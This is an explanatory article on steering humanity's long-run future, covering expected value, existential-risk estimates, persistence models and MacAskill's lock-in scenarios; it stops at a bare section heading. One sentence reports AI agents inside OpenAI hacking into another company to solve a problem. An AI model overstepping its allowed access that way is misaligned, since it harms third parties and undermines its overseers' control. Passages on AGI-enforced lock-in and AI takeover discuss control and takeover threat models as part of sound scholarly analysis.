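# Steering the probabilities of humanity's possible futures: away from extinction and toward a chosen target

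## What does it mean to shift the probabilities of possible futures?

In ethics and decision theory, steering the future means acting to make some possible courses of history more likely and others less likely. The idea appears mainly in longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter a great deal morally, and in the study of existential risk, which deals with events that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. A treaty, a war or a vaccine might change the odds of how the next thousand years go, even though nobody can choose the outcome.

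*The Choice Transition*, an essay about the forces that have driven history, places people today somewhere between blindness and control. The framers of the US constitution, the opponents of slavery and the founders of the United Nations all tried to shape the world on a large scale. Some of these efforts had significant successes, and all of them had important consequences that nobody expected. People understand long-run effects badly, many care more about the near term, and they find it hard to act together. These obstacles limit people's control over the future without eliminating it, so it makes sense to talk about shifting the probabilities of different futures rather than simply choosing one.

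### The basic terms

A *future* is one complete way that history could go from now on. There are more futures than anyone could list, and exactly one of them will happen. A *distribution over futures* assigns them probabilities that sum to one. Shifting the distribution means moving some probability from one group of futures to another, usually while leaving most of it where it was. This is much weaker than determining the future, which would mean putting all of the probability on a single future.

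A shift in probabilities is measured against a *baseline*, the distribution to expect if nobody takes the action in question. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical article about where people who care about the far future should put their effort, uses a baseline action in which a person wastes the time or money under their control. This comparison is slightly odd, since few people would otherwise waste the money, but it gives every action the same zero point. The world still changes in the baseline. If other people are already about to solve a problem, their work is part of the baseline, and a newcomer gets no credit for it.

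To compare two distributions one needs some measure of how good each is, and the usual one is *expected value*: multiply the value of each future by its probability and add up the results. For an action *a*,

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*f* | *a*) × V(*f*)

where the sum runs over all futures *f*, P(*f* | *a*) is the probability of *f* if someone takes the action, and V(*f*) is how good *f* is. The probabilities are partly a matter of fact. The values come from ethics, and people who agree about every probability can still disagree about those.

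*Extinction* means the end of humanity with no successors to carry on its civilisation. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader term. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An existential catastrophe is the occurrence of such an outcome. Because the definition refers to intelligent life rather than human beings, a world in which worthy descendants had replaced our species would not count. An existential catastrophe could also leave large numbers of people alive. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a stable totalitarian regime that covers the world and never ends. The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, however horrible, because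 humanity could eventually recover from it.

### Four futures and two actions

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only four possible futures. Each represents countless similar futures and is given a single value. The numbers are made up.

| Future | Value | Baseline | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lasting tyranny | −20 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
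| Mediocre survival | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| **Expected value** | | **38.4** | **43.2** | **44.8** |

The baseline figure is (0.20 × 0) + (0.08 × −20) + (0.40 × 20) + (0.32 × 100) = 0 − 1.6 + 8 + 32 = 38.4. Giving the tyranny a negative value ranks it as worse than extinction, which some people would dispute.

Action A, perhaps a very good defence against engineered plagues, halves the probability of extinction from 0.20 to 0.10. We have no reason to think that a narrowly rescued humanity would do better or worse than one that was never in danger, so we divide the freed 0.10 among the other three futures in proportion to their original probabilities. Each probability grows by an eighth. Preventing extinction therefore also makes tyranny more likely, raising its probability from 0.08 to 0.09. The gain from A is 4.8.

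Action B moves 0.08 of probability from mediocre survival to flourishing, perhaps by improving the institutions that a surviving civilisation would end up with, and leaves the probability of extinction unchanged. Each 0.01 moved adds 0.8, so the gain is 6.4. This is larger than A's gain, even though A is far better at preventing existential catastrophe, cutting the combined probability of extinction and tyranny from 0.28 to 0.19. Mediocre survival counts here as a disappointment rather than a catastrophe, which is a judgement about what "drastically" covers. If B had moved only 0.05, its gain would have been 4.0, which is less than A's.

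Only one of the four futures will happen, and its value will be 0, −20, 20 or 100, not the expected value of 44.8. The expected value describes the prospect at the moment of choosing, which is the only time it can help. Choosing B still leaves a one-in-five chance of extinction, but even if extinction follows, B was the better choice given what the chooser knew. If someone does nothing and humanity flourishes anyway, which has a probability of 0.32, that person deserves little credit.

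B moves only 0.08 of the probability. On the simplest way of matching up the two distributions, B changes which of the four futures arrives in 8 cases out of 100 and makes no difference in the other 92. Since history runs only once, whoever takes B will never find out whether theirs was one of the eight. A bad outcome can be evidence that somebody estimated the probabilities carelessly, but it is not enough on its own to show that they chose badly.

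### What kind of probability?

"Probability" has more than one meaning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) contrasts a person's estimate that one football team will beat another with the physical chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute. PhilPapers' *chance and objective probability* similarly distinguishes a degree of uncertainty, which is a state of mind, from a chance, which is a feature of the world. For humanity's futures, the relevant probability is mostly a degree of belief, and it has to be a *reasonable* one that fits the available evidence.

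Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, so in one sense there was never any danger. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because, given what was known then, there was some probability of disaster, and people can only base decisions on the knowledge they have. This seems right, since it would have been sensible for a physicist to ask for another month of calculation before the test, even though we now know the disaster was impossible. Objective risks still matter, because a reasonable belief is a belief about them, and Bostrom uses the best current estimate of what they are.

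Well-informed people can hold very different degrees of belief about such things. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy at one point put the probability of nuclear war with the Soviet Union somewhere between one in three and even, and another that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design American nuclear strategy, was absolutely certain such a war would happen. One common way to measure a person's degree of belief is to ask at what odds they would bet, but this doesn't work for human extinction because, as Bostrom points out, nobody would be left to collect. So requiring degrees of belief to be "reasonable" rules out wishful thinking and neglect of evidence, but it may still allow a range of numbers.

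If probabilities are degrees of belief, they can change without anything else in the world changing. Philosophers model a person's opinions with a probability function and learning as updating that function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes. An astronomer who recalculates an asteroid's orbit and finds that it will miss the Earth should lower her probability of extinction, but she has not made anyone safer, as she would by deflecting an asteroid that was going to hit. To tell whether an action shifts the distribution, we therefore compare two distributions based on the same evidence, one for taking the action and one for the baseline. Funding the asteroid survey in advance does count as a shift, because people who find a dangerous object early have a good chance of diverting it. The action must also cause the difference. A falling barometer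 is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle back up does not improve the weather.

### What if history is determined?

If the present state of the universe and the laws of nature together allow exactly one future, then that future has a chance of one and all others have a chance of zero. These chances were set before anyone worried about the future, so it can seem that there is nothing left to shift.

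A future can be uncertain to us whether or not it is already determined. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines predicting whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. There may be a 30% chance, and the outcome may depend on quantum randomness, on facts that are determined but unknown, or on something too hard to compute. The source of the uncertainty doesn't matter to whoever has to buy the bananas, and it doesn't matter when the possible event is a nuclear war either.

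Being uncertain about an outcome does not mean we can influence it. Someone watching a recording of last night's match may not know who won, but cheering will not change the result. The future is different because present choices are among its causes. Even in a determined world, the present leads to later events through what people decide and do in between. *The Choice Transition* argues similarly that physics remains fully predictive, but explanations of what happens in the world come to refer to evolution, then to culture, and now partly to deliberate choice. Smallpox is gone because people set out to eradicate it, and a complete description of the particles involved would not make that false. Determinism therefore does not support fatalism, the belief that things would turn out the same whatever anyone did.

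Comparing A and B is useful even in a determined world, where only one of them was ever going to happen and at least one column of the table therefore describes something impossible. An engineer can work out what a bridge would do under a load it will never carry, and she needs to know this to decide what loads to allow. Similarly, the person choosing between A and B doesn't yet know which one will happen, and the comparison helps determine the choice. Shifting probabilities in this sense doesn't depend on whether people in a determined world are free or deserve praise for choosing well.

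### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's two early papers did much to turn worry about doomsday into a question about probabilities. In 2002 he wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious when its probability is substantial and when human action can make that probability significantly larger or smaller. He also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

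Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, then used expected value to argue that reducing existential risk should take priority over settling space sooner, at least for utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most conservative figures. But galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays we can realistically affect last for years or decades, so *whether* settlement happens matters vastly more than *when*. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, presumably because ten million is one per cent of a billion. He therefore simplified the rule "maximise expected utility" to "minimise existential risk". This reduces the whole distribution to one number, by which A would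 be preferable to B in the table above.

Yudkowsky introduced the image of steering in a paper about what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He proposes coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He also observes that ruling out a narrow slice of humanity's possible futures takes less influence than directing humanity into one. If a slice has a probability of 0.01, avoiding it means moving that 0.01 to any other futures, whereas making it nearly certain means moving almost all of the other 0.99 into it.

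In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the alignment target of any system, whether a government, a firm or an AI, as the distribution of futures that it aims to create. Their next sentence mistakenly replaces the distribution with a single future, describing the choice of a target as the choice of *the future* the system will aim to create. Their formal model avoids this mistake. For each action, it multiplies the probability of each resulting state of the universe by how well that state fits the will of humanity (roughly, everybody's considered preferences about the future), then sums over states and all later times. It selects the action with the highest total. This has the same form as expected value, with fit in place of goodness.

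This rule does not quite match their definition. An agent that follows it would always rather have all the probability on the best-fitting states, and accepts a spread only because no available action gets rid of it. But a person can want a spread for its own sake. For example, they might want two peoples with incompatible hopes to have an equal chance of seeing theirs come true. A rule that only adds up the fit of separate states cannot represent that preference.

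## Can anyone tell which way an action shifts the far future, and does the shift last?

Anyone who wants to shift the probabilities of humanity's futures needs some idea of what they are now, but well-informed people give very different estimates. The best-known comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Nearly all of this risk comes from things people might do. Ord gives natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes only a one in ten thousand chance of causing such a catastrophe over the next century, and climate change one in a thousand. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of reducing such risks, sets Ord's figure beside the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that civilisation will collapse by 2100. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge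 to Longtermism* gives Rees's figure as the chance that humanity will not survive the century, which would be much worse than the collapse of civilisation.

Surveys collect many such judgements at once. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results it published in 2023. Eighty experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) made estimates, argued about them for months and revised them, but did not come much closer to agreeing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each researcher saw at most one of three versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard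 answered a slightly altered version of one of these. The newest figures in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the institute surveyed its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 6 |
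| Persuasion Tournament | Experts | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters | The same | 1% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no date | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
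| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event | AI advances cause it, slightly altered wording | 40–60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Some of the spread comes from asking about different events. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could leave the rest alive, so the last row is not an estimate of extinction. But wording also makes the answers inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing extinction by any route. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed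 by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some rare events.

The estimates also depend on who answers. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and its median was ten times that of the researchers. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from the perspective of people who already expect doom. The article gives the example of questions that required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. That fairly describes the survey's question about the overall effects of such machines, but the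 three extinction questions in the table contain no such assumption.

Other figures leave the range about as wide. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reports a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a still newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, but that is an opinion about policy, not a probability.

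People can sometimes know whether an action raises or lowers a probability without knowing the baseline. A seat belt makes death on the road less likely whatever the chance of a crash. But few actions affect the far future that simply.

### Which way does an action push?

Tarsney collects several reasons for doubt. Even well-qualified experts often forecast politics and economics badly, in some settings hardly better than chance, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts he studied declined toward chance five years out. Tarsney thinks this may be too pessimistic, since Tetlock's data show the experts getting worse but staying significantly above chance. Nobody has a good collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so the evidence about forecasting over millennia is indirect. It is also hard to find historical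 examples of people who predicted the distant effects of their own actions, except perhaps founders of family fortunes who correctly expected their heirs to be rich.

More data might not help us predict the far future, because human societies may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones, so a long-range forecast would need impossibly exact measurements. However, some broad features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Whether humanity still exists is a similarly broad feature, so it may be possible to say what makes survival more likely even though nobody can say who will be in charge or what they will believe.

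A deeper worry is that ordinary acts change who is born, and so have enormous effects that no one can foresee. A conversation that delays a couple by a few minutes can change which child they conceive, and that child may have millions of descendants. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendant, a hundred generations later, is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, and that this is a serious problem for any theory that judges acts by their consequences alone.

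The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no evidence favouring either possibility. If the unforeseeable effects of sparing her rather than killing her are exactly as likely to improve the future by any given amount as to worsen it by that amount, their expected value is zero, and the foreseeable effects decide the matter. The actual effects won't cancel, but the bandit has to choose without knowing them. Lenman doubted that ignorance alone justifies treating two possibilities as equally probable. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended the reply for cases like the bandit's, in which every reason to fear a distant harm from one option has an exact counterpart for the other.

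Greaves worried more about cases where there are real reasons on both sides but they are not symmetrical. Saving children from malaria may make the future population larger, because the children survive, or smaller, because parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them. A larger population might in turn be good or bad in the long run. People can study each of these mechanisms, but nobody knows how large the effects are.

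Defending the Earth against asteroids raises the same difficulty. A machine that can push a dangerous asteroid away could also push a harmless one towards us. Thorstad notes that Ord himself thinks researching such machines would be a bad idea, because their mining and military uses would create more danger than the machines remove. There is no reason why the danger from misuse should equal the natural danger, since one depends on how future governments behave and the other on how many large asteroids there are.

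Adding a small bonus to one option shows the difference between the two kinds of case. If two options really are balanced, a free lunch with one of them should settle the choice. That seems right for the bandit's unknown effects, but nobody torn about asteroid defence would make up their mind because the programme came with a free lunch.

One response is to insist on a single best estimate anyway. Tarsney does this by assuming that rational people assign precise probabilities to whatever matters for their decision. Conflicting reasons then always add up to some direction, but the direction may depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to average a range of estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asteroid defence removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from natural impacts and adds a chance from misuse of somewhere between 0.1 and 5 in a million. There are at least two ways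 to average those two ends, and neither is obviously right. The ordinary average is about 2.6 in a million, so the programme raises the risk of extinction overall. The geometric average, which people often use for quantities that span orders of magnitude, is about 0.7 in a million, so the programme lowers it.

Someone could instead keep the whole range of estimates, and say that an action pushes the right way only if it does so on every reasonable one. This reflects the evidence more honestly but leaves many important choices undecided. It also encourages people to look for actions whose effects are less mixed, such as funding the asteroid survey in the earlier example, provided that nobody builds a deflector until there is an asteroid that needs deflecting.

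Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to improving the far future than lack of power. Tarsney imagines someone with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to them. They could write a book of exact instructions for the people whose actions matter most, with enough new theorems and surprising correct predictions to persuade those people to follow it. Such a person could surely improve the far future. So research can reduce the doubt about which way an action shifts the far future, because that doubt is not a fixed fact about humanity's place in the world.

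### Later events that undo a shift

A change in the right direction may still fade, and some changes last but don't matter. Tarsney could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident of where it will be in a million years. He is interested in changes that both matter and last, which require two kinds of persistence. The better state has to endure once people reach it, and the worse state would have had to endure if they hadn't acted. If a country would have abolished slavery ten years later anyway, abolishing it now does great good for those ten years but doesn't change the far future.

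His model compares two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, assuming vitamin A supplements save one life per $3,000 and each life saved is worth 30 healthy years. He uses these 10,000 years as his unit of value. Spending the money on preventing existential catastrophe instead adds a small amount *p* to the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. The model counts only what happens after that point.

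From then on, the difference lasts until what he calls an *exogenous nullifying event*. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money helped to save. It could also be the rise of a new civilisation, on Earth or from elsewhere, in a world where humanity had died out. After either event it no longer matters how anyone spent the $1 million. If such events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−*rt*). If humanity never settles other stars, the expected value of the money is

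EV = *p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t* ≈ *p* × *v* / *r*

where *v* is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth and the integral runs over the next 500 million years, after which the Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable. The approximation is good unless *r* is extremely small.

Tarsney sets *v* at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, or 600,000 units. To estimate *p*, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the thousand years by at least one percentage point if everybody worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time, so its share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives 0.000000012 units per year. Preventing catastrophe therefore beats public health only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in more than 80 million years. He considers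 this extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner.

The result changes if humanity spreads through space. In his second model, people set out in all directions a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light, and 300 million people live around the average star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer can multiply the value of the money by ten thousand. The threshold in this model is 0.000135 per year, or about one event every 7,400 years.

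Ord's one-in-six risk, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.0018 per year, or 13 times the model's threshold. If the risk stayed at that level forever, the money would be better spent on public health, even if humanity could settle the stars. But the model's other numbers are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the threshold without any space settlement would rise to 0.006, well above Ord's rate.

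Nobody knows *r*, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty strengthens the case for preventing catastrophe. If *r* were one in a million and humanity settled the stars, the money would be worth 47 million units. Someone who gives space settlement a probability of one in a thousand, and gives the same probability to *r* being that low, would multiply 47 million by a millionth and get 47 units, compared with one for public health. But nearly all of this value comes from a future to which the person gives one chance in a million, and the money has two chances in 100 trillion of affecting whether civilisation gets that far. Many people distrust expected value when it depends on such tiny probabilities. Tarsney thinks longtermism passes his test but may require a willingness to accept this kind of gamble.

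He also suspects that *r* is higher for improvements to institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or would have made it themselves. If he is right, action A in the earlier four-future example has an advantage over action B that the table did not show.

### Constant danger and the time of perils

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simpler model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to reach a more sceptical conclusion. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and that in every century humanity has the same probability *r* of going extinct. (This *r* is a risk per century, and it covers extinction only.) Humanity gets the value of the first century with probability 1 − *r*, of the second with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the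 whole future is the sum of this series:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

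*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

and *r* has dropped out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% adds 0.1 to the chance of surviving and protects a future worth five centuries, so it gains half a century's value. Halving it from 2% to 1% adds only 0.01 but protects a future worth fifty centuries, which comes to the same half a century. If this model is right, the huge disagreements about the baseline make no difference to the value of a proportional cut in risk. A cut of fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is actually worth less when the danger is greater.

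Bostrom reached a very different answer in *Astronomical Waste* because he assumed that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now could last for billions of years. In the constant-risk model, a humanity that survives this century faces another that is just as dangerous. Half a century of life for everyone on Earth is still an enormous benefit, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be very valuable. But he denies that high estimates of the risk support the claim that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

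He tries several changes to the model. If each century's value is proportional to the square of its number, then cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, and cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 times. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk, but mostly for people who think the risk is small. If value doesn't grow and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century, which no one knows how to do, would gain only five-ninths of the present century's value.

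The best way to combine great danger now with astronomical value is the *time of perils* hypothesis. People often credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it is wise enough not to, and that one which gets through this period may be safe afterwards. If the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls for good to a lower level *q*, cutting this century's risk by *f* is worth

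*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than *fv*. The second is the better chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the figure drops to 0.4, because humanity probably won't survive it whatever anyone does now. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the figure is 1.6. The cut is therefore worth many centuries only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low.

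Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Greater unity would give governments a reason to protect everyone, but a state that already contains a twentieth of humanity would have at most twenty times as much at stake if it came to represent us all. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, they value additional consumption less and safety more, so the risk should first rise and then fall. In his model, however, the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. The model also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, which they have never done. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but those make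 up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk. A few colonists on Mars would do little to protect humanity from a hostile superintelligence, and settling far enough away to be safe would take many millennia.

These objections are good reasons not to be confident in the hypothesis, but even a small credence in it can make reducing risk now very valuable. Suppose the risk after two dangerous centuries were one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16,000 centuries, and someone who gave this scenario a 1% chance should still value the cut at 160 centuries. Tarsney reasons the same way about his uncertain *r*, but a 1% chance is not so small that relying on it looks like fanaticism. The disagreement is then about whether to give near-permanent safety a probability like 1% or a vastly smaller one. One argument that bears directly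 on this, which Thorstad leaves aside, is that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting a single power in charge of managing the risks.

### Could other changes last as long as extinction?

If one power could keep civilisation safe for ever, it could probably keep many other things the same for ever too. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this could happen within our lifetimes. He is replying to people who think that the effects of every change except extinction will eventually fade.

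He first argues that the effects of human extinction may be less permanent than they look. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he gives a chance of about one half that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the chance that nobody would replace us is only one quarter. If the replacements would do as well as humans, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us. These are guesses, but Tarsney's model allows for the same events, and anyone who argues that the effects of reforms fade over time should also consider whether the effects of preventing extinction do.

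MacAskill's main argument concerns *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Past societies kept changing because rulers died, could not control what their successors believed, and faced unexpected rivals and inventions. MacAskill thinks that advanced technology could remove all of these causes. History could then settle into one state after a long unpredictable period, as a roulette ball settles into one slot. Most of what follows depends on his assumption that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, and that very rapid technological progress will follow.

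**Enforced institutions.** A dominant government, or several governments bound by a treaty, could write a constitution and build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They would give the AGI control of the police and the army, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US constitution means.

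The copies and checks would deal well with forgetting and gradual corruption, which have ruined many human institutions. But they preserve whatever goal the system really has, so the builders must get that goal right at the start. They can't do this reliably yet. In the summer of 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, the Los Angeles Times reports. And if a case arose that the founders never imagined, the original system would answer it consistently, but not necessarily in a way they would have liked.

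MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Death has limited tyranny in the past. Stalin's successors, for example, dismantled parts of his system within a few years of his death. Immortality would keep the same person in power, but it would not by itself preserve their values, because a ruler who lives for ever can still change their mind, and copies who start out identical will have different experiences and may quarrel.

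To close this gap, he adds two technologies. People may become able to rewrite their own minds, so that a zealot could choose never to doubt again, and they may be able to choose the preferences of the beings who come after them. A dictator whose subjects were all made loyal would not need to spy on them. Adding these technologies would provide much more stability than immortality alone, but only if the people in power want to make their values permanent. Some would, and social pressure could push others to do the same, since refusing to make your loyalty permanent might look suspicious.

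**First claims to space.** If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first could keep it indefinitely. The race might start early, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, according to MacAskill. Distance favours the defender, who may have years of warning and a whole star's resources to draw on. But castles and trenches also favoured defenders until someone invented a way past them, so to last, the advantage would have to survive every later invention. Secure owners would control what happens to a star system, but they could still trade it, give it away or come to want something different. Claims to space could therefore fix the distribution of power, but they would fix values only if the owners' values were already fixed.

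Lock-in can begin before any of these technologies exists. A world government might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose each period carries a 10% risk of losing power. Ten periods of doubling length cover more than 10,000 years, and the government has a 35% chance of getting through all of them. Twenty periods cover more than ten million years, with a 12% chance. If the periods stayed at ten years each, the chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 0.003%. The better odds therefore depend on whether a government can use each period of power to secure a longer one at no greater risk. Past governments tried hard to entrench themselves and did not manage it for long, but they did not have AGI.

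MacAskill expects about a third of the uncertainty (variance) about how good the future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He doesn't derive this number, and readers who find AGI or explosive growth less likely than he does would have reason to lower it. Still, even a modest chance of lock-in would mean that an action's trajectory impact, the part of its value that comes from making a surviving future better, could last as long as the effect of preventing extinction.

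A lasting effect is useful for steering only if people can tell whether it will be good, so the earlier doubts about direction apply here with more at stake. Preventing a permanent world dictatorship very probably improves the far future, because the people most likely to seize power over the whole world are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. Whether the far future would go better under American or Chinese dominance is much harder to judge. MacAskill thinks that anyone willing to judge an AI takeover worse than human control has no strong reason to refuse to judge this too. But refusing can be reasonable, because the considerations about rival countries conflict in the way Greaves described.

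He also suggests that the founders of the United States may already have steered the far future. Their liberal values have survived for about 250 years and could last indefinitely if the country builds superintelligence first and uses it to enforce institutions based on those values. The founders would then have had the kind of influence they wanted. They had good reason to expect the constitution to help their grandchildren, but they could not have known that superintelligence would make their influence permanent.

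## Is avoiding extinction the whole of the aim?

Bostrom thought that preventing existential catastrophe should come before everything else, because so many people could live after us. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) quotes one of his later estimates, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Few ordinary good works could do as much good, which is why Bostrom recommended Maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, to anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity.

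In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that this argument applies to more than preventing catastrophes. If the future is astronomically large, anything that permanently changes how well it goes has astronomical stakes, and preventing a catastrophe is only one way to do that. He called such changes *trajectory changes*. The US constitution may have been one, since its framers could easily have written a different document and it has been hard to change ever since. Edison's light bulb was not, because someone else would have invented it a little later. A reform that made the whole future one per cent better would be worth as much as raising the chance of having that future by one per cent, say from 80% to 80.8%. Beckstead agreed that extinction is a far bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but the size of a problem doesn't determine how much good one more person can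 do by working on it.

Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, because getting stuck forever in a radically bad state is an existential catastrophe. He also thought that Beckstead had made his principle more likely to be true by weakening it, which made it less useful. Weakened far enough, a principle becomes "do what is best", which helps nobody. But Bostrom added a proviso, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they are spread across the range between, people need a more complicated calculation.

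### Splitting an action's value in two

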